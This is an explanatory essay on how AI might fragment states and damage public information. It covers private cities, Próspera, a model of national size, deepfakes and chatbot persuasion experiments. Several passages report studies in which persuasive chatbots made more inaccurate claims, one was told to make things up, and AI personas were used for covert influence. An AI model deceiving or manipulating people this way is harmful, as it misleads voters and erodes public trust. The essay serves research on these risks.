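AI will favor small groups if one successful attack is enough to achieve their aims and the defender can't protect everything. That is most likely with biological weapons, hacking and sabotage of power or water. AI would also have to provide the planning and secrecy, which were scarcer than drones in the June 2025 operations. An attack like Ukraine's by a group with no state behind it would be strong evidence that this has happened. Open-weight models would also have to stay close behind the best closed ones, since a group that depends on a company's servers can lose access or attract attention.

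Large states will gain more if cheap interceptors arrive in large numbers, if the best weapons need live data that few countries can collect, or if wars last long enough for manufacturing capacity to determine who wins. They will also gain if they can use surveillance to find attackers before they strike. As the Iranian case showed, identifying people is much easier after they have acted than before, so a state may punish nearly every attacker and still fail to prevent the first attack. The threat of punishment would deter people who want to survive and rule, but not those willing to die.

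The result could also vary with wealth and geography. Singapore could surround its port and power plants with guns, lasers and cameras. A poor government with few loyal police couldn't protect a long pipeline that way, and a militia that can shut the pipeline at will has a good chance of collecting a share of the revenue.

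## City-states and private governments

A militia that lives off a pipeline has power but does little governing. For fragmentation to last, cities, companies or other small groups would have to provide the security, courts and rules that people now get from the state. Samuel Hammond thinks AI could let them do this by cutting the transaction costs that made large governments worthwhile.

### What private bodies could take over

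Suppose 200 households on a street want a night patrol. Someone has to knock on doors, agree on what each household will pay, check that the guards turn up and collect from people who don't pay. It is easier for the city to tax everyone and run a police force. If each household had an AI agent, the agents could settle the terms in minutes, and cameras could check the guards' rounds. But a household that refused to pay would still enjoy a safer street. The neighbors could prevent this with a gate that opens only for people who pay, which helps explain why Hammond expects private government to come with walls.

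One of Hammond's examples is the airport, which he compares to a company town in Part III of his series for the Foundation for American Innovation because it acts as a landlord and leaves most of the work to contractors. A private company can exclude people and doesn't have to respect their rights the way a government does. Hammond thinks people can trust it anyway because it has competitors, a reputation to protect and contracts that limit what it can do. Airports are an awkward example because most cities have only one or two, so travelers can't easily punish a bad one, and because federal officers do nearly all of the security screening in the United States.

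Ride-sharing fits his argument better. Cities used to license taxis partly because passengers on the curb couldn't tell a good driver from a dangerous one. Apps such as Uber replaced much of that oversight with customer ratings, location tracking and automatic pricing. Hammond notes that in markets like New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. He describes this as a small change of regime, from a public commission to competing private platforms. But New York's taxi commission still licenses Uber's drivers and sets their minimum pay, and the state still has the power to punish a driver who attacks a passenger.

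Hammond expects the same thing to happen to other kinds of regulation. AI arbitrators could settle business disputes, and insurers could use AI to check whether a factory is safe instead of waiting for a government inspector. He says this would in some ways reverse the changes of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when governments took over much of the work once done by private guards, local schools and mutual-aid societies.

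Lower transaction costs can also favor large bodies. Railroads made supervision easier in the nineteenth century, and the US federal government grew. AI could likewise help a large government supervise its staff, so the outcome depends on whether public or private bodies make better use of it. Hammond expects private bodies to win in liberal countries because they adopt AI faster and face fewer legal limits. His prediction therefore depends partly on governments adopting AI slowly, and a government that adopted it quickly could avoid that outcome.

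### Hammond's path from 2024 to 2045

In his most detailed forecast, Hammond assumes that the US government hardly changes while AI keeps improving. By 2027, synthetic content makes up most of what is online, and self-spreading AI programs infect computers around the world. Governments rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications infrastructure. By about 2029, AI can do most tasks as well as a person and learns office jobs by watching people do them. Congress panics but passes nothing radical enough to keep up.

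In the early 2030s, public agencies fall behind. Three people with a team of AIs can build a company worth billions, and regulators can't track everything such companies do. New medicines pile up at the Food and Drug Administration, so states pass laws that let patients bypass it. AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and businesses turn to private arbitrators whose AI judges can read a vast amount of evidence and decide in an afternoon. Falling tax revenue also leaves the government with less money to catch up.

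In this scenario, capable robots arrive in the second half of the decade. Families leave public schools for AI tutors and high-tech boarding schools. Neighborhoods buy drones and link hundreds of doorbell cameras into private surveillance networks, which alert residents when a known thief walks past. The federal government hands so much of its work to companies that it mainly manages contracts.

In the 2040s, many cities give up their charters and become companies, roughly on the model of Singapore. Investors pay for security and other public services and recoup the money through land rents, which should rise as the city becomes safer. Checkpoints scan every self-driving car that enters, and sensors test wastewater for engineered germs. Rural people risk attacks by militias and drug cartels. The US military still exists but focuses almost entirely on threats at home. In the "free city" of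 Solano County, California, engineers prepare to switch on a superintelligence, and nobody can stop them.

The early steps in Hammond's scenario require only that government be slow, but the later ones require it to give up power. Hammond doesn't explain why a federal government with an army would let cities run their own borders. Contracting out a service doesn't transfer that kind of authority. A private arbitrator's decision, for example, matters today largely because a public court will enforce it.

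His defense of private government also weakens as the story goes on. He argues that people who dislike the rules of an airport, employer or homeowners' association can leave. But by the 2040s, few people without private security go outside the city limits except to travel between secure zones. A company has much less reason to treat residents well if leaving is dangerous and every other safe city has its own entry requirements.

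### A model of how large countries should be

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) models how the cost of government affects the best size for a country. In the model, more taxpayers share that cost in a larger country, but one government has to serve people who want different things. The best size balances these two effects.

In this model, the world is a line of length 1 with people spread evenly along it. A person's position represents both where they live and what they want from government. Each country has one government, in the middle of its territory, which costs a fixed amount k however many people it serves. Citizens split this cost equally, so each pays k/s in a country of size s, and doubling a country's size halves each person's tax.

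People far from the government get less out of it, because its laws and services suit them less well. Radax (2009), in *The Number and Size of Nations Revisited*, writes the benefit to a person at distance l as g(1 − al). Here g is what government is worth to someone right next to it, and a measures how quickly that value falls with distance. Distances within a country run from 0 to s/2, so the average is s/4. The average person therefore loses g × a × s/4, or gas/4, and the full cost per person is:

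k/s + gas/4

Making a country slightly larger lowers the tax and raises the cost of distance. The total is lowest when these two changes cancel out, which happens when k/s² = ga/4. Solving for s gives √(4k/ga). Since the whole line has length 1, the best number of countries is 1/s, or:

N = √(ga/4k)

If ga is 1 and k, the cost of government, is 0.01, the best number of countries is five. If AI then cuts k to a quarter of that, or 0.0025, the best number rises to ten. A fourfold fall in k always doubles the best number, because k is under a square root.

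The benefit of redrawing the borders to create more countries is fairly small. With five countries and the old costs, each person bears 0.05 in tax and an average of 0.05 in distance costs, for a total of 0.10. After the price falls, the total is 0.0625 with the same five countries and would be 0.05 with ten. People therefore get three quarters of the possible saving without any change to the borders. Radax points out that the model ignores the very high fixed costs of changing borders, which could easily outweigh the remaining quarter of the saving.

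AI could also make distance matter less. A national government might use it to offer services in every language or adapt school lessons to each district, which would lower a. If a and k both fell to a quarter of their old values, the best number of countries wouldn't change. In the model, therefore, AI favors smaller countries only if it makes government cheaper faster than it helps large governments satisfy people who disagree.

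The number of countries also depends on who sets the borders. When voters choose them, the model gives √(ga/2k) countries, about 41 percent more than the best number. People near a border pay as much tax as people near the capital but get less for it, so they may vote to leave even if their gain is smaller than everyone else's loss. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore 2012) explains that dictators tend to create countries that are too large because they care less about what their subjects want. If AI makes rulers less dependent on their citizens, it could therefore push toward larger countries while cheaper government pushes toward smaller ones.

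The model's exact numbers are not very reliable, because it makes every country the same size, whereas the real world has a few giants and many small states. When Radax let people cluster in some places instead of spreading evenly, the finding that voters create too many countries depended heavily on the pattern of settlement. The trade-off between sharing costs and satisfying people who want different things is more believable than any formula for the number of countries.

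### Trade, defense and rich regions

A small country can be rich if it can sell to the whole world. When trade barriers are high, companies sell mainly at home, so a larger country means a larger market. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg tested this idea in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* and found that the economic benefits of size depend on how open a country is to trade.

This is a problem for Hammond's path, in which cheap local energy and robots reverse globalization, because cities that stop trading lose one of the main things that lets small jurisdictions prosper. He could reply that a city won't need a large market if robots make almost everything locally. That might work for food and furniture, but much less well for advanced chips, whose factories are so expensive that they need customers all over the world.

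Defense also favors larger countries, because more people can share the cost of an army. Spolaore explains that large, centralized countries have the advantage in a violent world, while peace makes it safer to be small. But the growth in small countries can partly undo that peace. More countries means more pairs of neighbors who might fight, so the total number of conflicts can rise even if each dispute is less likely to turn violent. Hammond's scenario for the 2040s is full of militias and cartels, and under this model, that much danger should push cities to join together.

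A rich region that shares its taxes with poorer ones would keep more money if it became independent, so if AI makes a few places enormously rich, they will have the strongest motive to leave. A government could offer such a region lower taxes to stay, but the region would have to trust the government not to cancel the deal once leaving has become harder. Spolaore describes a case in which an international promise helped. After separatist violence in the 1960s, Italy signed a treaty with Austria in 1971 that gave the German-speaking province of Bolzano more autonomy, including over its finances, and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. Wealthy AI regions might accept a similar deal instead of independence.

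### From online communities to charter cities

People hoped technology would free them from large governments long before today's AI. In Part II of the series for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond traces this hope to Timothy Leary, a psychologist famous for promoting psychedelic drugs. In 1977 Leary told a Libertarian Party convention that a worldwide computer network would enable a revolution against the established order. Around the turn of the century the Extropians, an online group that included future AI theorists and cryptocurrency pioneers, debated superintelligence and how people might govern themselves on Mars.

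*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, predicted that digital money would let the rich put their wealth beyond the reach of tax collectors, so governments would have to compete for them as businesses compete for customers. In *The Network State* (2022), the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan proposed starting a country as an online community. The community would then buy land in many places and eventually seek diplomatic recognition, which existing states would have to grant.

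In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed a version that governments could agree to, the charter city, in which a developing country hands thinly populated land to an outside administration with better rules. *Próspera*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria, describes the project of the same name on the Honduran island of Roatán as one of the most advanced attempts. A company registered in Delaware founded the project in 2017 with about $120 million from investors including Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman.

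Honduras changed its constitution to allow zones with their own rules, taxes and administrators, known by the Spanish initials ZEDE. One of them, Próspera, relies heavily on insurance to make businesses follow its rules, much as Hammond's AI underwriters would. In August 2026, la diaria reported that Próspera claimed more than 500 active companies and 1,700 residents from 40 countries. Próspera also advertises faster medical research, but Fernando García Rodríguez, who led the previous government's campaign against the zones, told the newspaper that researchers there were working without any certification. Leaders of the neighboring village of Crawfish Rock say they were not consulted when an earlier government, which supported the zones, made its deal with the investors, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Crypto Bros Are Trying to Bankrupt Honduras for Scuttling Their Private Cities*.

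### How Próspera stands in 2026

Próspera is still operating, although in 2022 the Honduran Congress repealed the laws that created it. In September 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that those laws had violated the constitution. The judges also voted eight to seven to make the ruling retroactive, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*, so under Honduran law the zone never had the power to govern.

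La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports that the businesses are still operating, but without the legal conditions that attracted them. Próspera's chief executive, Erick Brimen, says that it had about 600 companies and 3,500 jobs at its peak, and that the legal fight has kept new investors away. Próspera still announced a collaboration with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA in July 2026, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

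The dispute became a criminal matter in September 2026. Jorge Colindres, the zone's top administrator, swore in a "civil prosecutor" whose duties were to include collecting taxes by force and keeping public order. Six days later, the Honduran state attorney's office filed a complaint against both men for treason and usurping public functions. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that the company, which says it isn't a party to that case, proposed talks the next day. The company argues that the Supreme Court ruling itself protects property that investors acquired in good faith. Honduras may therefore let the companies keep their buildings while denying them any right to govern.

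Próspera has fought Honduras mainly through a lawsuit, in which it first demanded more than $10 billion, roughly a third of the country's annual output (The Intercept, 2024). By late 2026 the claim was about $1.63 billion. The case is before a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's center for disputes between investors and states. Honduras withdrew from ICSID in 2024 but rejoined in March 2026 under its new president, Nasry Asfura, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026).

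That month the tribunal refused to rule on Honduras's objections to its jurisdiction before hearing the rest of the case. The tribunal notes in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) that Honduras had invoked its essential security interests under a trade agreement with the United States. Quintero (2026) reported in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* that, according to Honduras's state attorney, the arbitrators would visit in October to inspect the investments. A win could bring the investors a great deal of money, but that payment would not give them back the zone.

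Próspera provides little evidence about whether AI can run a government, because AI didn't create it. It is more useful as a test of how a private jurisdiction survives when its host country reverses its policy. Honduras took away the zone's powers through a vote in Congress and a court ruling, without needing military force. The company's best defense depends on treaties between states, so a project meant to escape the state still relies on states for protection.

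### Would larger neighbors conquer them?

Hammond himself makes the main objection to a world of small, competing jurisdictions, which is that weak cities would have to merge or be conquered and would soon form nation-states again, as Europe's principalities did. He thinks AI may be a dramatic enough technological change to prevent this and make small jurisdictions viable. Yet in his scenario for the years to 2045, strong states conquer failed ones, and he describes America's patchwork of small jurisdictions as unstable.

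AI could also make conquest more profitable. Much of Singapore's wealth comes from the skills of its people, who could leave or stop working if an invader took over. If a city's wealth came mainly from data centers and robots, an invader could capture them and keep using them. In Hammond's scenario for the 2040s, almost everything is plentiful except land and capital, which an army can seize. Defenders could destroy or lock the machines first, but that would ruin their own city.

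Still, small countries often survive beside much larger ones. Spolaore notes that the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1946 to 193 in 2012. Many of the newer members could never defeat their neighbors in a war, but unlike private cities, they are recognized by other states. When one country invades another, other governments can object that it broke international law. If a government sends police into a private zone on its own territory, most other governments will treat it as an internal matter.

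Alliances are the most obvious way for small jurisdictions to protect themselves. Fifty cities of a million people each could match a neighbor of 50 million, but each city would be tempted to let the other 49 pay. They would need agreed contributions, a joint command and a way to punish cities that contributed too little. AI could make contributions easier to check. But an alliance that can collect money and command soldiers is close to a federation. Outside threats helped turn the American states and the Swiss cantons into countries in this way, so a successful alliance may protect the cities from conquest but also merge them into one country.

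Cheap drones might make a city too hard to occupy, but they wouldn't stop a neighbor from cutting off its food, power or internet connection. A coastal city with its own port would be much safer than one in the middle of a hostile country.

A city could instead rely on a powerful patron. The United States already defends many smaller states, and a great power might protect a private city that hosted its data centers or a naval base. Próspera's supporters hoped for this kind of help. Before the 2025 election, Donald Trump endorsed Asfura, whose party had created the zones. Asfura's government has nevertheless continued the legal fight. In Stone Cold Truth's *Próspera Under Attack*, Trump's longtime ally Roger Stone argues that Honduras is wasting American goodwill, and says that local officials on Roatán have declared 267 of the zone's businesses illegal. Stone openly supports Próspera, and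 other reporting hasn't confirmed the number. If he is right, having allies in Washington has done little for the zone so far. A patron has many interests in a country and may not give priority to a few hundred companies on an island.

Dependence on foreign AI would be harder to avoid. Hammond imagines rich neighborhoods with their own clusters of AI chips, which keep working during network outages. But his story begins with governments rushing to nationalize computing infrastructure, and he never explains how private neighborhoods later acquire it. He also expects the power to approve new AI systems to pass from governments to the companies that own the infrastructure. Such a company could limit the independence of any city that ran its courts, cameras and border checks on the company's servers.

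A city-state that ran its own AI would again face high fixed costs. If a city of one million needed a $10 billion data center to defend itself against AI attacks, each resident would have to pay $10,000. In a country of 300 million, the same data center would cost about $33 per person. In the country-size model, needing such a data center would raise the fixed cost, k, and favor larger countries, even if AI made courts and tax offices much cheaper.

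Open-weight models can make a city less dependent on foreign AI suppliers, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. A city with such a model and its own chips could keep its courts and cameras running for years after a foreign supplier cut it off. But its chips would wear out while its rivals' AI improved, and the city would eventually have to buy new chips from a country that could refuse to sell them.

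## Fake content, AI persuasion and public trust

Hammond's path to private cities begins with synthetic content taking over the internet. People stop accepting the same facts, which makes them harder for a government to lead. AI can damage public information by leading people to believe false content, or to doubt true content because they know how easy faking has become. It can also talk people into a political view without faking anything. Researchers have tested persuasion far more thoroughly than the other two effects.

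### False content that people believe

In January 2024, about 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a synthetic version of President Joe Biden's voice told them to "save their vote" for November and skip the primary. The caller ID imitated that of a local political official, which made the call look real, according to *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues.

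A fake like this has to reach people who have some reason to believe it and little time to check it. The robocall reached such people days before the primary. AI made the voice cheap to produce, but the callers still had to get it to thousands of phones. The scheme could still fail if people hung up, recognized the trick, heard a correction or voted anyway. Days later, US regulators banned AI-generated voices in robocalls (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*).

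Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry most about the volume of AI-generated content. They use the term "epistemic flood" for when producing plausible content is far easier than checking it. If an AI writes a false story in ten seconds and a fact-checker needs two hours to refute it, the AI can write 720 stories in the time it takes to refute one. However, fact-checkers can safely ignore stories that nobody reads.

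The quality of fake content is probably no longer the main limit on its influence. Park and Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and misinformation*, reviewed 24 empirical studies and concluded that language models can write highly convincing misinformation. But even convincing misinformation may reach no one, or only people who already agree with it.

### True content that people doubt

The liar's dividend is the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. Suppose a video shows a mayor taking a bribe, and the mayor says AI made it. If one such video in a hundred is fake, few people should believe the denial. If half are fake, then without other evidence the video is as likely to be fake as real. The mayor can benefit without making any fakes, because other people's fakes have made the excuse plausible.

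The excuse that a video is fake is less convincing when other evidence supports the video. Suppose investigators also find a bank deposit that matches the alleged payment in size and date, and that such a deposit would turn up by chance in only one case in twenty. Even if half of such videos are fake, the chance that this one is real rises to about 95 percent. Courts and newspapers can check this kind of evidence, but it takes time, and people have to trust whoever does it. A voter who sees only the video and the denial may believe the politician they prefer.

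Voters can't rely on AI to identify fakes either. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

The liar's dividend is hard to measure because an election result doesn't show how many people dismissed a true story. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore who has studied deepfakes in several countries, considers the slow loss of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports his view that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as made up. If he is right, even a fake that fools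 nobody can do harm, because it shows people what the technology can do.

### How well chatbots persuade

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one, but only if the person keeps talking to it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on 76,977 adults in the UK in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI that argued for a set position, then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

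When the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to offer plenty of facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Appeals to people's moral values were less effective than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, whereas two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The team also had a small open-weight model draft at least 12 versions of each reply, and a second model picked the most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with or ahead of the older GPT-4o. A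 small group could therefore run a persuasive AI without any company's safeguards.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. But when they told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. David Rand, who worked on the study, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

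Persuading people about candidates was harder, at least in the United States. For a study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and assigned each to a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News reports that after about six minutes, the pro-Trump chatbot had moved Harris supporters almost four points toward him on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Harris chatbot had moved Trump supporters about 2.3 points toward her. Few people changed how they planned to vote. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), people who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by roughly 10 points.

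Presumably most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump, so they were harder to persuade. Facts about policy were more persuasive than talk of the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

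### AI against champion debaters

The 2025 experiments showed that AI can persuade people, but they did not show that it persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with online workers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in opinion on a 100-point scale.

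| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

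The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the number of claims it makes. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. People could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the 2025 study, by comparison, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

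This comparison favors AI in one respect, because everyone had to type. Canvassers and debaters are used to speaking, and voters may trust a neighbor at the door more than a stranger in a chat window. The result does apply to text messages, which American campaigns send by the billion.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could get people to act, which is different from changing what they think. The models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

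The conversations that changed the most opinions were different from those that won the most petition signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds, but the worst of eight methods for getting people to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and won signatures mainly among those who already did. This suggests that in an election, AI might help more with getting supporters to vote than with converting opponents. But these experiments didn't require anyone to leave home, and voting takes far more effort than signing an online petition.

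AI can also persuade people to give money. In the comparison with human experts, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

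### Why an election is harder

A message can persuade only the voters who receive it. Researchers can pay people to receive one, but a campaign has to compete for voters' attention with work, family, sport and the other party. Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to talk with its AI and 1 percent of them do. If the conversation changes the votes of 5 percent of those 10,000 people, the campaign gains 500 votes. A television advertisement that reached 600,000 of the same million voters and changed one vote in a thousand would gain 600.

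*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated these costs from two experiments with more than 10,000 people. In the first, a conversation with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for undocumented immigrants was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher. More than half of each effect remained after five weeks. In the second, a newer model was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion came to an estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI was cheaper but much harder to use on a large scale, because campaigns can buy more airtime more easily than they can find more people willing to chat.

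Rival messages reduce the effect further. Each participant in the American candidate experiment spoke with a chatbot arguing for only one side. In a real campaign both parties could use AI, and each might win back much of what the other gained. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies behind the best models could influence a contest by deciding which positions their AI will argue for.

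Some researchers think the experiments understate the danger. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, argues that people encounter AI continuously in daily life and may trust it more when it is part of a search engine or messaging app. He also notes that participants knew they were talking to an AI, but that probably made little difference, because Chen and colleagues found the chatbot equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. Repeated exposure is a better reason for concern, because an effect that fades within months matters much more if people talk to the same assistant every day.

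People also increasingly start these conversations themselves. Hundreds of millions use chatbots each week, and some ask about politics. Unlike a campaign, a company whose chatbot voters already use doesn't have to find them and hold their attention.

### Elections in 2024 and 2026

False claims about vote counting, mail-in ballots and voting machines spread widely during the 2024 American election. Most used old techniques, such as plain text posts and real pictures taken out of context, rather than the AI fakes that many experts had expected to disrupt the election. The most widely shared AI content supported stories people were already telling. For example, after Trump and his running mate falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, people shared large numbers of AI-made pictures on that theme. Tuquero quotes Paul Barrett of New York University, who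 concluded that misleading voters hadn't required generative AI.

Safeguards may have helped limit fake content. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, Meta made political advertisers disclose their use of AI, and OpenAI banned campaigns from using its services. It is hard to tell how many fakes these measures prevented, because people might have made few even without them.

By the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, far more AI content was circulating. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. One realistic video showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat running in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won, and their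 party won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted.

More than 90 percent of the spending supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The advertisements may have had some effect even though those candidates lost. It was a bad year for Republicans, and a candidate who lost by ten points might have lost by eleven without them. But the results rule out an effect large enough to overcome an ordinary swing in public opinion.

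Many of the advertisements weren't made to look like real footage. One put El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse, dressed in Greek armor. A Texas programmer told KPBS that an AI advertisement makes him think the campaign doesn't care what it is doing. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects viewers to be unable to tell AI footage from real footage by 2028. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, but not all require a label. The midterms were therefore a better test of whether cheap AI advertising wins elections than of the effect of fakes that nobody can detect.

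Foreign campaigns also had little visible success. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but the efforts appeared minimal overall. Some campaigns may come to light only later, and falsehoods in private messages are much harder to track than those in public posts.

### Invented people

Influence campaigns can also use AI to invent authors for their content. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to create seven fake journalists and write articles in their names. The operatives had placed almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized publications around the world, whose editors apparently found the writers believable. CNA reports that most of the stories were about relations between the United States and Iran, not the US midterm elections.

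Schroeder and colleagues warned in 2026 about coordinated AI personas, which could extend this method to thousands of accounts. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it. If 40 members of a local parents' group oppose a new school, the other members may assume that most parents do. One operator with AI agents could run all 40 accounts, give each a job and a sense of humor, and have them chat about football for months before mentioning the school. The operator would only have to lie about the account holders' identities.

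Known operations are still much cruder than this. In early October, Doppelgänger, a campaign backed by the Russian state, used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts on X, boosted by more than 1,000 automated accounts. Before the midterms, three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from within their own circles, according to the analysis firm Graphika. Personas that join existing communities could avoid this problem, because real people would already be there to read their posts. They would still have to avoid detection by platforms, and a group that meets in person would eventually become suspicious of members who never turn up.

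When governments ask the public for comments, officials often treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows the subject. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that this stops working once anyone can have AI write such a letter, even if every sender is a real person with an honest opinion. Identity checks would keep out invented people but wouldn't show which real ones cared. They would also connect people's names to their political speech, which would make it much easier for a surveillance state to monitor them.

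### Demand for misinformation

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. False stories were already plentiful before generative AI, and most people ignored them. The people who sought them out usually wanted support for something they already believed, and could easily find it. If so, a thousand times as many fakes would mostly compete for the same small audience.

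*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the evidence from 2024 and found that AI's predicted effects on elections had not appeared and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. The Springfield pictures fit this finding well, since the politicians made their claim before the AI images appeared. The midterms were a harder test because spending on AI advertisements had grown more than 3,000-fold, but there was no comparable effect on voters. The sceptics have so far been right that a flood of AI content does not decide elections.

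Their argument is weaker when applied to persuasion through conversation. In the experiments, AI also persuaded people who disagreed with it. Among those who opposed the position at first, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various groups of human persuaders. A person who asks a chatbot which party has the better housing policy may also get misinformation without looking for it. The remaining protection is that most people don't spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot, but that could change quickly.

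Limited demand for fake content doesn't prevent the liar's dividend either, where politicians escape blame by calling real evidence fake. A corrupt politician's supporters already want a reason to disbelieve the evidence, and the spread of fakes gives them one.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on a wider set of dangers: manipulation, people handing their thinking over to AI, and feedback loops in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output. According to the paper, these loops are already making ideas more alike and may also split people into groups with different pictures of the world. So there is firmer evidence that AI makes people's ideas more uniform than that it leaves them unable to agree on facts.

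Persuasion has the strongest experimental support of the dangers in the review, because researchers have repeatedly assigned thousands of people at random to talk with an AI and measured how their views changed. The evidence that AI persuasion changes elections is far weaker. To test this better, researchers could offer AI conversations to a random sample of voters during a real campaign, without paying them to take part, then check public records to see who voted. They would still need surveys to find out whom people voted for, since the ballot is secret.

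## Who will produce and control public knowledge

Habits about where to look things up can last for decades, long after the effects of a single AI conversation fade. If people come to get most of their facts from AI assistants, public information could deteriorate in several ways. People could split into groups that use different assistants and believe different things. A government or company that controls the main assistants could decide what everyone hears. Or people could stop doing the work that produces knowledge, such as reporting, research and writing up solutions for others.

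Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. An AI assistant controlled by a censor could give a whole country the same information, some of it false. Competing assistants would weaken the censor but might leave people with fewer facts in common. Competition also would not supply the missing news in a town where no reporter attends council meetings.

### Geipel's three scenarios

*The Post-Truth Information Environment, Artificial Intelligence, and International Security* (Geipel, 2025) describes three futures that partly match these problems. In "competing realities", AI makes convincing falsehoods so easy to produce that each side in a conflict can supply its own version of events. Authoritarian governments manage what their citizens believe and spread flattering accounts abroad, while chatbots pick up and repeat the planted falsehoods. This scenario combines capture with a split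 into separate sets of facts.

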